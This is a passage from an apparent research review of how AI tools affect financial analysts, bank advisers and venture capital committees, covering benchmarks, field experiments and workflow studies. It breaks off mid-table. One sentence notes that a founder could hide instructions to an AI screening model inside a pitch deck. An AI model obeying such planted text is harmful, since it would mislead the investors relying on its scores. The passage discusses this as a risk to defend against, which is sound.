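The results may differ because the tools did different jobs. Analysts mostly used ChatGPT for routine work such as summarising, which left them more time to think, whereas Mercury gave them more to consider. This is plausible, but these studies didn't test both tools on the same analysts. Some of the harm from a ban may also come from the disruption of suddenly losing a tool that people have built into their routine.

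AI has a clearer advantage when the task is to find a stated fact. In *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation* (Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2025), three professional financial analysts answered questions about large European banks using thousands of pages of the banks' disclosures. Working by hand, they took about four minutes per question, and 53% of their answers matched those of an earlier research team. When they had to accept the first answer from a tool built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, they took under a minute per question, and 59% of the answers matched.

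The six-point difference could easily be chance. Accuracy improved more when the analysts could ask the tool follow-up questions or open the documents, and they still averaged only 1.2 minutes per question. But they had seen the questions they were answering at least two weeks earlier, which may have helped. The time saving is much larger and harder to explain away. It would total about 200 hours if analysts answered all 150 questions for each of 29 banks.

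Professionals report a similar gap between speed and results. AllMind's *AI in Asset Management* (2026), a software vendor's review of published surveys, reports that 69% of the asset managers in Mercer's survey said AI had made their operations more efficient, but only 8% said it had improved investment returns. Even the 8% is uncertain because the managers used no common method for measuring AI's contribution to returns. In a survey of brokerage analysts by Christ and colleagues, cited by Xue and colleagues, only 9% said AI made their forecasts more accurate.

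### How well does AI do an analyst's work by itself?

Mercury was new in 2023, and AI models have improved greatly since then. The latest tests suggest they are now good at much of an analyst's research but still unreliable at building financial models.

Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* has 927 questions of the kind a second- or third-year investment banking analyst might get. Models can search company filings and the web, look up share prices and use a calculator. An answer that gets an essential fact wrong scores zero, however good the rest is. On 9 June 2026, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.9%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 56.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 with 53.9%. By 19 August, according to AllMind, the best score had reached 60.6%, and the best model got 50.9% of questions completely right, compared with under 46% in June.

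These scores are lower than some on the previous version, Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, only because the new version is harder. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.4% on v1.1 in May.

Scores also varied widely between tasks. In June, the best models scored above 70% on comparing a company's results with expectations and on general questions about filings, but none scored above 23% on financial modelling or on analysing the prices paid in past takeovers. Those last two tasks take many steps, so errors can build up.

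Some of the lost marks are debatable. One question asked whether the health insurer Centene had to pay a rebate to policyholders in 2020 or 2025. The expected answer was no. The model replied that Centene had owed none as a single company but had paid rebates in individual states, including $87.5 million in Missouri in 2025. This answer scored 60%, though an experienced analyst might well have preferred it. Three other AI models grade the answers, and they can only apply the criteria they are given.

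Building financial models in spreadsheets is harder still for AI agents. MBABench 2.0, a test on Snorkel AI's leaderboards, has 101 expert-written tasks in which an agent must build such a model. OpenAI's Astra passed 16 tasks (15.8%) using the company's Codex software, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 passed eight using Claude Code. The leaderboard is undated, but both models are from the second half of 2026.

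*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) compared AI research reports with 100 by professionals, covering 25 large US companies. According to AllMind, the professionals scored 2.84 out of 4 and the best AI agent scored 2.31. The AI reports included almost every section the instructions asked for, but used much the same template to forecast every company's finances. They left out measures that matter to a particular business, such as sales of a new iPhone in a report on Apple, and didn't examine what would happen if their assumptions were wrong.

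This test dates from April, so newer agents may have narrowed the gap. Until the gap closes, reviewers should watch for these omissions, which are easy to miss in a report that has every expected heading.

### A banker who didn't improve the advice

An adviser can also affect what clients do with a recommendation. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) separated this effect from the quality of the advice in a field experiment at one of Germany's largest savings banks. The bank was considering letting customers invest in personal loans, and the researchers used past loans with known outcomes.

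Researchers first trained a model on about a million loans to predict which borrowers would default. It was right 73% of the time on loans it hadn't seen. In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each judged ten loans, saw the AI's risk ratings, and then gave their final recommendations. The bankers moved towards the AI's view, but about 30% of their final recommendations still differed from the AI's. Their recommendations were about three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance.

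The researchers then recruited 137 customers at two branches and analysed the answers of 130. Each customer had €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans, decided once alone, then received advice and decided again. For some participants, the bank paid out the result of one randomly chosen decision. The experiment had three arms:

| What customers were told | Source of the advice | Customers analysed |
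|---|---|---|
| The advice comes from an AI | AI alone | 45 |
| The advice comes from a banker who worked with an AI | Bankers with AI | 42 |
| The advice comes from a banker | Bankers with AI, with the AI's part undisclosed | 43 |

The advice was right for seven of the ten loans in every arm, but customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when they knew a banker had worked with the AI than when the advice came from the AI alone. The two sets of advice differed for some loans, which could have affected this result. But for the four loans where the advice was identical, customers followed it 79% of the time when it came from the banker and AI, and 68% when it came from the AI alone.

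Yang and colleagues estimate that payoffs were about 45% higher with the banker involved. The benefit in money was real but much smaller than 45%. The researchers analysed the logarithm of each payoff, which gives total losses a great deal of weight. If a default wipes out the whole €100, avoiding one default in every 12 or so loans would be enough to produce the 45%, but would save only about €8 per loan on average. The gain came almost entirely from riskier loans.

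### Why customers listened to the banker

Customers followed the advice about as often when they believed it came from a banker alone as when they believed it came from a banker and an AI, so the idea that the two would catch each other's mistakes doesn't seem to have persuaded them. The banker's involvement raised agreement by 21 points for riskier loans, but the difference for safer loans was smaller and statistically uncertain.

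In 2024 the researchers ran an online version with 87 usable participants. Everyone received the same advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. People again followed it more when a banker was involved, by about seven points. They weren't simply assuming bankers knew better, because before they learned who their adviser was, they had guessed that bankers were right less than 70% of the time. People who felt unsure of their own decisions had more emotional trust in the banker, meaning they felt comfortable relying on her, and this trust was linked to following the advice.

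The field experiment didn't test bankers working without AI, so it can't show whether the customers would have done better with traditional advice. The bank also gave customers the most common recommendation from several bankers but described it as one banker's, and an individual banker's advice would sometimes have been worse.

A person can therefore improve clients' decisions by helping them act on good advice. Suppose clients are right 50% of the time on their own and the advice is right 70% of the time. If 40% of clients follow the advice and the rest rely on themselves, clients will be right 58% of the time overall. If a banker's involvement raises adoption to 55%, they will be right 61% of the time with the same advice.

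The same effect makes bad advice more harmful. If the advice is right only 40% of the time, the banker's involvement reduces the customers' accuracy from 46% to 44.5%. She makes the advice more persuasive whether or not she has checked it, and customers usually can't tell whether she has. A bank could put an adviser's name on unread AI output and get the same increase in trust without giving customers the protection they think they are getting.

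Clients also respond to AI advice when no banker is involved. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions either a cautious or an aggressive AI recommendation for a hypothetical portfolio. About 81% changed their portfolios, typically moving about halfway towards the recommendation. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

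*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) tested financial advice on 285 US adults, keeping the recommendation the same but varying its style and stated source. Style affected how people judged the message and its safety more than the source did, and people preferred the expert style even without a label. An AI system can easily copy that style, so clients need a better way to know whether an expert was involved. An adviser could tell them what she checked and where she disagreed with the AI.

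### Workload, ranking and review

A firm that gives its analysts an AI research tool should probably not increase the number of companies they cover at the same time. In the FactSet study, the average team followed 22 companies and issued about five forecasts a year for each, or about 110 in total. The tool's launch added about five sources to a report. If an analyst needs three minutes to check each one, that is 15 minutes per report and about 27 hours a year. Those hours would not be spread evenly, because companies tend to announce their earnings in the same few weeks. An analyst who revises four forecasts in a day would need an extra hour on one of her busiest days.

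The firm could spread the work during those weeks or let analysts postpone less urgent updates. It could also limit how much the tool returns. Xue and colleagues suggest that tools should rank and reconcile evidence. For example, a tool could list first the three facts that would most change the earnings forecast, and show the best evidence for a higher figure next to the best evidence for a lower one. The analyst would start with these and look through the rest only if she was still unsure.

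Like filtering, ranking can hide important evidence, so someone should occasionally read the full, unranked list. The firm should also test the ranking on companies with unusual businesses, since AI reports tend to miss measures specific to one company.

Xue and colleagues also recommend closer review when workloads are high. Reviewing every forecast made on a busy day would be too broad a rule, because in their comparison about six in ten forecasts came from days when the analyst revised several. A firm could instead run a simple statistical forecast alongside the analyst's and review the cases where the two are far apart. The random forest was more accurate than the analysts on average, though access to later data may have inflated its measured accuracy. The reviewer should see the analyst's main assumptions and the strongest evidence against them, so that she doesn't have to work through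 all 24 sources again.

The FactSet study didn't test any of these changes. A brokerage could do so in one earnings season by giving half its analysts the ranked version of a tool and half the full version, then comparing their forecast errors and hours worked. A bank that advises customers would need to measure both how often its recommendations are right and how often customers follow them. If it tracked only the second, it would rate advisers highly for persuading customers to take bad advice.

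## How much authority do investment committees give to AI?

In an investment firm, analysts and advisers make recommendations, but the committee decides. A firm that uses AI must therefore choose how much authority to give it. Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young private companies, are good to study because regulators supervise them relatively lightly, leaving the firms free to hand over as much of the decision as they like.

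Few investment committees give AI much authority. Axios' *New VC job* (2026) reports that QuantumLight Capital leaves final investment decisions entirely to AI, while General Atlantic's committee has a non-voting AI member. Executives at B Capital compare AI to a smart, ambitious intern who is eager to please, and they wouldn't let an intern decide on investments. *EIC Fund's Philipp Spenger on the Future of VC* (Atanasova, 2026) cites a survey by the software vendor Affinity in which the share of investors using AI for investment decisions rose from 13% to 28%. Those figures could include investors who only ask a chatbot to summarise a pitch, so they are a poor measure of how much authority AI has.

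*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account. The researchers interviewed 30 partners and technical staff between May and December 2025. They deliberately chose firms that use AI heavily, mostly in Europe and North America, and found some interviewees through referrals. The interviews are good evidence of what early adopters do, but they can't show how common any practice is.

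### From a thousand leads to a vote

Venture firms used to find companies mainly through their contacts. At the firms interviewed, software now also searches company registers, job adverts, web traffic and programmers' activity for signs that a startup is growing. A model then scores the companies, and those above a threshold go to a person. One firm's system narrows about 1,000 leads a week to a few dozen. Another firm estimates that only the top 5–7% of teams get a partner's direct attention.

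Ronco and Barontini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Venture Capital operations*, also found that screening was the most common use of AI, though only 31 of the 458 European investors they approached replied. The appeal of screening with AI is its speed. Vismara, Latifi and colleagues, in *Generative AI-powered venture screening*, had an AI agent sort 61,814 startups for a German firm, Freigeist Capital. They estimate that it worked 537 times faster than an analyst who spends two hours on each company, which comes to about 13 seconds per company. They measured how well the agent grouped similar companies but did not test whether it could pick successful ones.

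The firm next investigates the remaining companies. AI makes pitch decks, call transcripts and contracts searchable, and drafts parts of the investment memo. Partners still meet the founders, and interviewees considered these meetings essential, especially for the youngest companies. Finally, the committee reads the memo and votes.

At nearly all these firms, only people have the formal authority to approve or reject deals. But a filter has practical power that the firm's rules may not cover. If "a few dozen" means 40, the software has rejected 960 of the week's 1,000 leads before a partner looks at any of them, and the committee can overrule only the recommendations it sees. Partners control the filter indirectly when they set its threshold, and some firms let more weak companies through to avoid losing unusual founders. A committee that wants to control its own decisions should therefore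 approve the threshold as well as the deals.

*DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026) describes a system that Sapphire Capital Partners, a UK fund manager, uses to screen applications from startups. The system can automatically reject an application that scores too low, but only a person can approve an investment. Anyone who overrides a recommendation must give a written reason, which improves the record but also makes disagreeing with the system more work than agreeing with it.

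### Five arrangements

Committees can give AI anything from no role to complete control.

| Arrangement | What the AI can do | Who can approve a deal | How the AI can affect the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee without AI | Nothing at this stage | The committee | Only through an earlier filter |
| AI organises the evidence | Summarise documents and draft parts of the memo | The committee | It may omit or distort something |
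| AI criticises the memo | Raise objections before the vote | The committee | Partners may drop a good deal or trust a weak one that got few objections |
| AI holds a veto | Keep a deal off the agenda | The committee, if the AI favours the deal | The committee never considers what it blocks |
| Investment by algorithm | Approve and reject | Nobody needs to | It determines every investment |

Most firms in the interviews use AI to organise the evidence. Sapphire tested this on 20 new applications, each reviewed by one analyst working by hand and another using DealsFlow. Average analyst time fell from about 45 minutes to 19, including checking and corrections. However, 14 of the 20 DealsFlow reports needed at least one correction, and reviewers found nine important issues that the reports had missed. A fuller memo also doesn't guarantee a better vote, since analysts' forecasts got slightly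 worse after FactSet added AI to its platform.

Some firms also use an AI critic to look for weak arguments and missing evidence before the memo reaches the committee. The critic needs the original documents too, because it may not be able to detect from the memo alone that the author left out a lawsuit.

Only two firms in the interviews went further. At one, the committee consists of two partners and a model, and the partners consider a deal only if the model recommends it. The other has no conventional committee and invests when several models recommend a deal. But it never leads a funding round, invests only on predefined terms, and judges founders partly by the record of their earlier backers. It therefore relies on other investors' judgment even though its own decisions are automatic, so its example doesn't show that software could replace those investors.

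### Why people keep the vote

Interviewees said the pension funds and other investors who supply a venture firm's money are backing its partners, not its models. These investors expect reasoning they can trace and a person they can hold to account. Some regulated firms must also document human sign-off. These are good reasons to have someone answerable for each investment, but they don't show that people choose better companies than AI does.

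Another reason is doubt about whether the models can give an independent opinion. Several interviewees had explored letting AI cast an indicative vote, but worried that the models were too agreeable or too fragile. Agreeableness is a particular problem in venture capital because founders write pitch decks to persuade. A model that repeats a deck's optimism adds little to a discussion that may already be too optimistic.

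To correct for this, DealsFlow has the same model review its first scores as a sceptic. The software accepts only reductions, of up to 20 points out of 100 in each category. On past investments, this second pass lowered 95% of overall scores, by about three points on average, and the scores then matched the eventual results slightly better. Tang and Carson didn't test a reviewer that could also raise scores, so the improvement may have come just from asking twice.

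Hellmann and colleagues also argue that the best investments look strange at first, so an investor needs conviction and gut feeling to back them. They think AI can have neither, because it isn't sentient and doesn't bear the consequences of a decision. Even if that is true, a fund still needs to know whether its partners' feelings help them pick winners. Sapphire's records provide little evidence that they do. The size of the fund's first cheque, a rough measure of its conviction, was no better than chance at predicting which investments it would later write off. But the fund had already approved all of these companies, so its partners' conviction may have helped at an earlier stage. Partners also have an interest in believing that their judgment can't be automated.

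### What a veto does to the results

Suppose a firm considers 1,000 deals, 50 of them good. Its committee approves 60% of the good deals and 5% of the bad ones. Its model approves 70% of the good and 10% of the bad. If their errors are independent and the firm requires both to approve, it invests in 42% of the good deals (60% of 70%) and 0.5% of the bad ones.

| Rule | Good deals approved | Bad deals approved | Share of approved deals that are good |
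|---|---|---|---|
| Committee alone | 30 | about 48 | 39% |
| Model alone | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| Both must approve | 21 | about 5 | 82% |
| Either can approve | 44 | about 138 | 24% |
| Both must approve, but the committee copies the model half the time | 28 | about 50 | 36% |
| Both must approve, but the committee always copies the model | 35 | 95 | 27% |

The best rule depends partly on how many investments the firm can afford. If it has money for 20 and picks them at random from the approved deals, about 16 will be good when the committee and the AI must both approve, 8 when the committee decides alone, and 5 when either can approve a deal.

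The choice is harder for a firm that can afford every approved deal. Compared with the committee alone, the veto loses nine good deals and avoids about 43 bad ones. It pays only if the average good deal it loses would have gained less than about 4.75 times what a bad deal loses. At Sapphire, the 15 current holdings that had at least tripled in value were together worth 4.6 times their cost, a gain of 3.6 times. If the lost deals would have gained that much and the bad deals would have lost everything, the veto would pay. But if one of the nine lost companies would have returned 50 times its cost, the veto would leave the firm worse off.

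Some venture firms guard against this with a championing rule, which lets a single partner make an early investment without majority support. The rule resembles the one where either can approve, and firms that use it accept more failures for a better chance at a rare big success. Hellmann and colleagues also cite a study of startup competitions, which found that the companies judges disagreed about did better later.

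The benefit of the veto depends heavily on the committee judging deals independently of the model. Under this rule the committee sees only deals the model has already approved, so it has some reason to trust them. If it follows the model half the time, the firm approves fewer good deals and more bad ones than the committee would have approved alone. If it always follows the model, the second approval has no effect, although the minutes will still record that both approved. The same problem arises to a lesser degree if the same polished decks sway both the partners' judgment and the model's output.

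To keep the committee's judgment independent, the firm could hide the model's scores until after the vote. It could also put some deals the model rejected on the agenda without marking them as rejected.

### Did the model already know who had won?

Nobody knows a model's real approval rates as precisely as in this example. Startups take years to succeed or fail, so researchers often test models on old companies. The model may then get the outcome from its training data or the web.

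*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on the careers of 9,000 founders, 9% of whom had built very successful companies. The researchers removed names, employers, universities and exact dates to stop the models from recognising the founders. They then asked two other models to identify 300 of the successful founders. The model with web search identified 15%, down from 77% when the researchers had hidden little more than the founders' names. The model without web search identified about 1%, down from 17%.

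Anonymity also made the models look worse at picking successful founders. When the researchers hid only the founders' names, 45.8% of the founders that GPT-4o picked had succeeded. With fully anonymous profiles, this fell to 29.1%. The fuller profiles contained more useful detail, but Chen and colleagues suspect that more of the gap came from the model recognizing the founders. A fund that tests a model on its own old deals, with the company names still in the files, could easily overestimate the model's ability for the same reason.

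Even 29.1% is higher than the success rate the model's picks would have in practice, because only about 1.9% of real startups succeed on this scale. If GPT-4o approved the same shares of successful and unsuccessful founders in the real population, about 7% of its picks would succeed. The figure for leading venture firms is 5.6%, but the two aren't directly comparable because the firms choose from different companies and have to persuade founders to take their money.

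In *When Career Data Runs Out*, Ihlamur (2026) used the same dataset to study how well a founder's career predicts success. Founders who had previously sold a company or taken one public were more likely to succeed, but 84% of the successful founders had done neither, and the careers of that 84% looked almost the same as those of founders who failed. A simple rule that picked everyone with an earlier sale or stock market listing scored 0.29 on the benchmark's main measure, while a language model given no training examples scored 0.13. Ihlamur's best model scored 0.28 on a separate test set and found only 73 of 405 successful founders. Ihlamur thinks this is about the limit of what career data can show, but another system had reached 0.37, so the limit is probably somewhat higher.

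The DealsFlow test used actual applications. Tang and Carson studied 142 investments that were at least three years old, including 43 that Sapphire had written off. The system would score a randomly chosen investment that had not been written off above a randomly chosen write-off 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

However, information about the outcomes could have reached the system in several ways. Its model's training data ran to May 2026, after most of the outcomes had occurred. Its web searches had no date limit, and the official company register gave each company's current status, which could reveal that a company had since closed. The system found outside evidence in 64% of the categories it checked for companies that had more than doubled in value, compared with 38% for write-offs. The successful companies may have had more outside evidence available when they applied,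 or journalists may have written about them later. Tang and Carson say they can't tell which.

They did avoid another error by leaving out recent investments. Sapphire had written off none of the 73 companies it backed in the previous two years, because those companies had little time to fail. Across all 243 investments, the year of investment alone separated write-offs from the rest 72% of the time. If recent investments had been included, a useless tool that happened to score recent applications higher could have looked as good as DealsFlow.

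### A test with no answers to remember

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), avoided the problem by testing predictions about the future. It used 30 technology projects that had launched on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter after the models' training data ended and were still raising money. Models and people read the same anonymous 500-word summaries and predicted which projects would raise the most. The researchers registered the predictions in advance.

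Each predicted ranking was compared with the actual one on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average result of guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 0.74. The best of three current or recent MBA students with business or investment experience scored 0.45, and the combined ranking from 346 managers scored 0.19. With only 30 projects, the gap between the best model and the best student was not quite statistically significant. A second test, on 26 projects and with no human participants, gave slightly lower scores, but broadly the same models did well.

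Averaging the best model's rankings with the best student's gave 0.67, which was worse than the model alone. Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap". It is a warning to firms that assume adding a person must improve the result, but the comparison doesn't test a veto, which combines the two judgments differently.

This is good evidence that language models can rank written pitches, and the models were from 2025, so current ones may do better. It is weaker evidence about committee votes, because Kickstarter backers decide within weeks whether they want a product, while a venture investment can depend on years of hiring, competition and further fundraising. The human judges also couldn't meet the founders, and experienced investors think those meetings give them an advantage. A fairer test would have a model and a committee record separate predictions on live deals, with and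 without founder meetings, and compare them with the results several years later.

### Filters that learn from past deals

Venture investors' past decisions show well-documented gender and ethnic biases. Interviewees warned that a model trained on those decisions may favour founders who resemble the ones investors backed before. If a firm uses such a model to filter applications, the bias can affect every application rather than only the deals one partner handles.

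Some firms hide founders' gender from the model or give less weight to elite universities and famous employers. Hiding gender may not be enough, because a model can sometimes infer it from other details. Ihlamur's data gives some support for reducing the weight of prestige, because the failed founders that the model wrongly picked had more prestigious educations on average than the successful founders it picked correctly. Other firms leave out founder data altogether. The algorithmic firm used earlier investors' records instead, but those investors may have had the same biases.

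Filters can also favour familiar businesses. Bonelli's *Data-driven Investors* found that venture firms that adopted tools such as machine learning moved towards startups whose businesses resembled ones investors had already tried. They got better at avoiding failures among these startups but became less likely to pick a rare major success. HEC Paris's summary of the research counts companies that went public or produced many patents as major successes. The evidence suggests that the tools caused the change. An early version of the study dates from 2022, so it doesn't show whether today's language models have the same effect. But it suggests that the good deals a model rejects may be worth more than the ones it approves, which would make a veto costlier than in the example above.

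Data tools can also help founders whom investors would otherwise miss. A study summarised by ECGI, a corporate governance research network, found that venture activity in regions with little venture capital rose by roughly 10–30% after a data-driven firm made its first investment there. Both findings can be true, since a firm could look in more places and still prefer familiar kinds of business.

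Interviewees said some founders added keywords to their websites and profiles that they thought AI filters searched for. Some investors admired this as resourcefulness and used later meetings to separate substance from presentation, while others added checks. A more deceptive founder could hide instructions to the model in a pitch deck. DealsFlow has defences against this, but Tang and Carson didn't test them.

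DealsFlow also limits the score for a factual category, such as sales or market size, when the deck is the only evidence. This reduces the benefit of exaggerating, but it can penalise an honest founder who has attracted little press coverage. In the trial with 20 applications, reviewers found outside support for seven of the 32 categories that the system had marked as unsupported. Founders outside the main cities or without well-connected friends may be more likely to be penalised in this way. Tang and Carson didn't measure whether the system disadvantaged any group.

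### The companies a firm never hears about again

A fund eventually learns which of its investments failed, but it usually doesn't learn which of the companies it rejected would have succeeded. Sapphire had invested in all 243 companies in its records, so the test could not show how many good applicants DealsFlow would have turned away. A filter that rejects excellent companies can therefore look successful for years if the companies it accepts do reasonably well.

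Tang and Carson recommend that people review a sample of automatic rejections. This review would catch obvious mistakes, such as a filter that misreads a whole industry, but reviewers can't measure how many good companies the filter misses from a small sample. In the example above, the model rejects 870 deals, of which 15 are good. A random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including none of the 15, and a reviewer might not recognise a good company even if the sample included one.

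The firm could also check public records each year to see which of the companies the filter rejected had closed, raised more money or been bought. It should do the same for companies that people rejected, so that it can compare the filter's mistakes with the committee's. The comparison would still be flawed, because venture funding makes a company more likely to succeed. Some rejected companies will have failed because nobody funded them, and those rejections will look correct in the firm's records.

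## Does the design of the work matter more than the strength of the model?

A venture fund whose AI filter rejects too many good companies could pay for a stronger model or change how its partners use the current one. Many researchers and consultants now say that firms gain more from changing the work. But most experiments vary only the model or only the work, so they can show that a change helps but not that it helps more than the alternative.

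### Two models in two workflows

To compare the two changes, a firm would have to test two models in each of two workflows. The table gives invented results for a firm that rates companies. Each figure is the share of ratings that are right.

| | Old workflow | New workflow | Gain from the new workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| Stronger model | 66% | 85% | +19 points |
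| Gain from the stronger model | +6 points | +15 points | |

The stronger model adds 6 points in the old workflow and 15 in the new one. The new workflow adds 10 points with the weaker model and 19 with the stronger one. This could happen if, for example, analysts in the old workflow pasted short extracts into a chat window, which gave both models too little of the file to perform at their best.

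A firm that made both changes would gain 25 points, but how much it credited to each would depend on which it made first. If it bought the model first, it would gain 6 points from the model and then 19 from the workflow, and conclude that design matters more. If it changed the workflow first, it would gain 10 points from the workflow and then 15 from the model, and conclude that the model matters more.

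The answer also depends on how much the model or the workflow changes. A minor model update might add one point, and a new template for memos might add none. The size of a model change can't be measured on the same scale as the size of a workflow change, so a manager would do better to compare the cost per point gained. If a new model costs £50,000 a year and adds 6 points, the firm pays about £8,300 per point. If a new workflow costs £200,000 in staff time and adds 10 points, the firm pays £20,000 per point. The model is then better value, even though it adds fewer points.

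A firm could run this test by assigning cases at random to the four combinations. With these accuracies, about 75 cases in each would give it an 80% chance of detecting that the new workflow is better on average. It would need about 780 cases in each to have the same chance of detecting that the workflow helps the stronger model more than the weaker one.

### Startups that learned where other firms use AI

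The best evidence that the arrangement of work affects a firm's results comes from *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, March 2026), a field experiment with 515 startups. All the startups received AI credits, access to leading models and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of how other firms had reorganised production around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

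The startups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the other group, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to acquire paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They also wanted 39.5% less outside investment, while their demand for labour stayed the same. Both groups had the same tools, so better models can't explain the difference.

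The gains in revenue were largest among roughly the top tenth of firms, so the 1.9 figure doesn't describe a typical startup. For example, if nine in ten firms earned $1,000 either way, and the tenth earned $10,000 without studying the cases and $27,000 after studying them, average revenue would be about 1.9 times as high with the cases, even though most firms gained nothing. The amounts could also be small. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* gives the example of a startup that went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme.

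The cases covered business models as well as workflows, so some firms may have earned more because they copied a better business idea. A young company can also reorganise much faster than an audit firm with approved methods and thousands of staff. The experiment didn't deliberately vary the strength of the model, so it can't show how much a better one would have added.

### Copilot changed email but not meetings

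*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when people get a new tool and little else about their work changes. Between September 2023 and October 2024, an experiment at 66 large firms gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to a random half of 7,137 workers. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

Workers who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a drop of 31%. The average reduction across everyone assigned to receive Copilot was 1.3 hours. But the time people spent in meetings didn't change significantly, even though they used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else.

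The researchers think coordination is the most likely reason. A worker can change how she handles her inbox by herself, but she needs her colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting, and the typical worker had only one close colleague with Copilot. Workers who had more colleagues with Copilot didn't change their meetings more than others did, but this was a weak test because even in that group, only 37% of close colleagues had it on average. People may also have saved time in meetings and used it to get through more business. The kinds of meetings they attended hardly changed, which counts somewhat against this second explanation.

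Copilot use varied widely between firms. Workers with a licence used it in 6% of weeks on average at one firm and 75% at another. Differences between firms explained about 26% of the variation in use, compared with 12% for workers' earlier habits with email, meetings and documents. Training and management may be responsible, but the researchers observed neither. They also couldn't see the content of anyone's work, so they measured time and not quality.

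### When structure helps and when it gets in the way

In December 2025, the economics consultancy Analysis Group announced a randomised experiment to test structured guidance on its own staff (Analysis Group, 2025). Employees extracted information from published research. Some used AI tools independently, while others also received training and guidance designed for the task. In *From Tool Access to Workflow Advantage*, an interview that the firm published, the economist Timothy DeStefano explains that such guidance can separate what the AI extracts from what a person must verify, and say when to rerun the AI or consult a specialist.

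DeStefano says the guidance moved people's effort away from extraction and towards critical review. Neither the announcement nor the interview includes figures for speed or accuracy, though the firm has promised a paper. So far, the evidence that guidance improved quality is largely what participants in a pilot said about their own work. Analysis Group helped run the experiment, employs the participants and published the early findings, so a replication at another firm would be especially useful.

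A larger experiment supports the general idea, though its participants weren't professionals. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) had 800 online participants prepare for a humanitarian negotiation using 15 documents. Some had no AI, some had an ordinary chatbot, and others used a professional framework for identifying where the parties agree, what interests lie behind their positions and what one's own side can't concede. AI had completed the framework in advance for some of this last group, and filled it in gradually for the rest as they asked questions.

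People prepared more completely with AI than without it, and more completely with the framework than with the chatbot. Having the AI fill in the framework beforehand made no detectable difference to completeness, but participants found that building it up gradually took less effort. The framework helped mainly with matters it mentioned. Participants didn't get better at covering the risks of a proposed deal, and they rarely asked the AI to verify or challenge its analysis. A law firm that gave its staff a similar framework would need to include both steps explicitly.

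Requiring people to follow a set process can also make their work worse. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 388 employees of the retailer Gap Inc., all of whom had Copilot. Their task was to write, in pairs, a plan for using AI in their part of the business. Half the pairs worked however they liked. The other half had to meet by video, talk the plan through, and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. The pairs who had to follow this process produced far fewer documents, and those documents were worse.

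All the structured sessions took place in the afternoon and all the others in the morning, so tiredness could explain part of the difference. A bigger problem was that few people followed the protocol. Of the 165 people whose behaviour the researchers could classify, 77 never managed to meet their partner online, and only 37 used Copilot together as intended. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well the protocol works when people follow it, but better evidence that a firm should test a new workflow on a small scale before relying on it.

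### What training did at Boston Consulting Group

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on consultants, which is now mostly of historical interest because it used the April 2023 version of GPT-4. In the experiment, 758 Boston Consulting Group staff did realistic consulting work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and short training on how to prompt it. About half developed ideas for a new shoe, and the rest used a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in.

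| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: quality out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Brand case: right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand case: coherence out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe project, GPT-4 raised quality by 1.3 points, far more than training in how to prompt it, which added less than 0.2. But the training was only a few videos and documents, a very small change to the way people work.

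The training looks worse on the brand case. Consultants who received it were faster and more persuasive than those who had only GPT-4, but they were right less often. The 11-point gap in accuracy falls just short of significance at the 5% level. According to the Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed a crucial clue in the interviews, and consultants tended to trust it. The training may have made them more willing to use GPT-4's answer without making them better at judging it.

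The researchers deliberately chose a case that GPT-4 would get wrong without considerable help. A current model might well find the clue, in which case the same training could make people more accurate by encouraging them to rely on the model. The value of teaching people to use a tool therefore depends partly on whether the tool can do the task.

### Thirteen models in the hands of professionals

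Experiments that keep the work the same but vary the model can show what a more capable model adds. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers short tasks from their professions, such as revising a report or evaluating a supplier's contract. Some worked without AI, and the rest used one of 13 language models through a similar chat window. Experienced people from the same fields graded the results out of seven.

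Each additional year of model progress reduced the time people took to complete tasks by about 8%. On a 25-minute task, that saves two minutes in the first year and, if the trend continues, more than eight minutes after five years. The saving was about 11% a year for analysis and writing, and about 5% for tasks that involved several steps with other software, though the 5% could be due to chance. Participants had to carry out those steps themselves, so the 5% figure is a poor guide to today's agents.

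The quality of people's analysis and writing, by contrast, was no better with the strongest models than with weak ones, although it averaged 3.5 without AI and 4.3 with it. Merali also had graders score what the models produced by themselves, and the approximate results give real figures for the two-by-two comparison.

| | Person working with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
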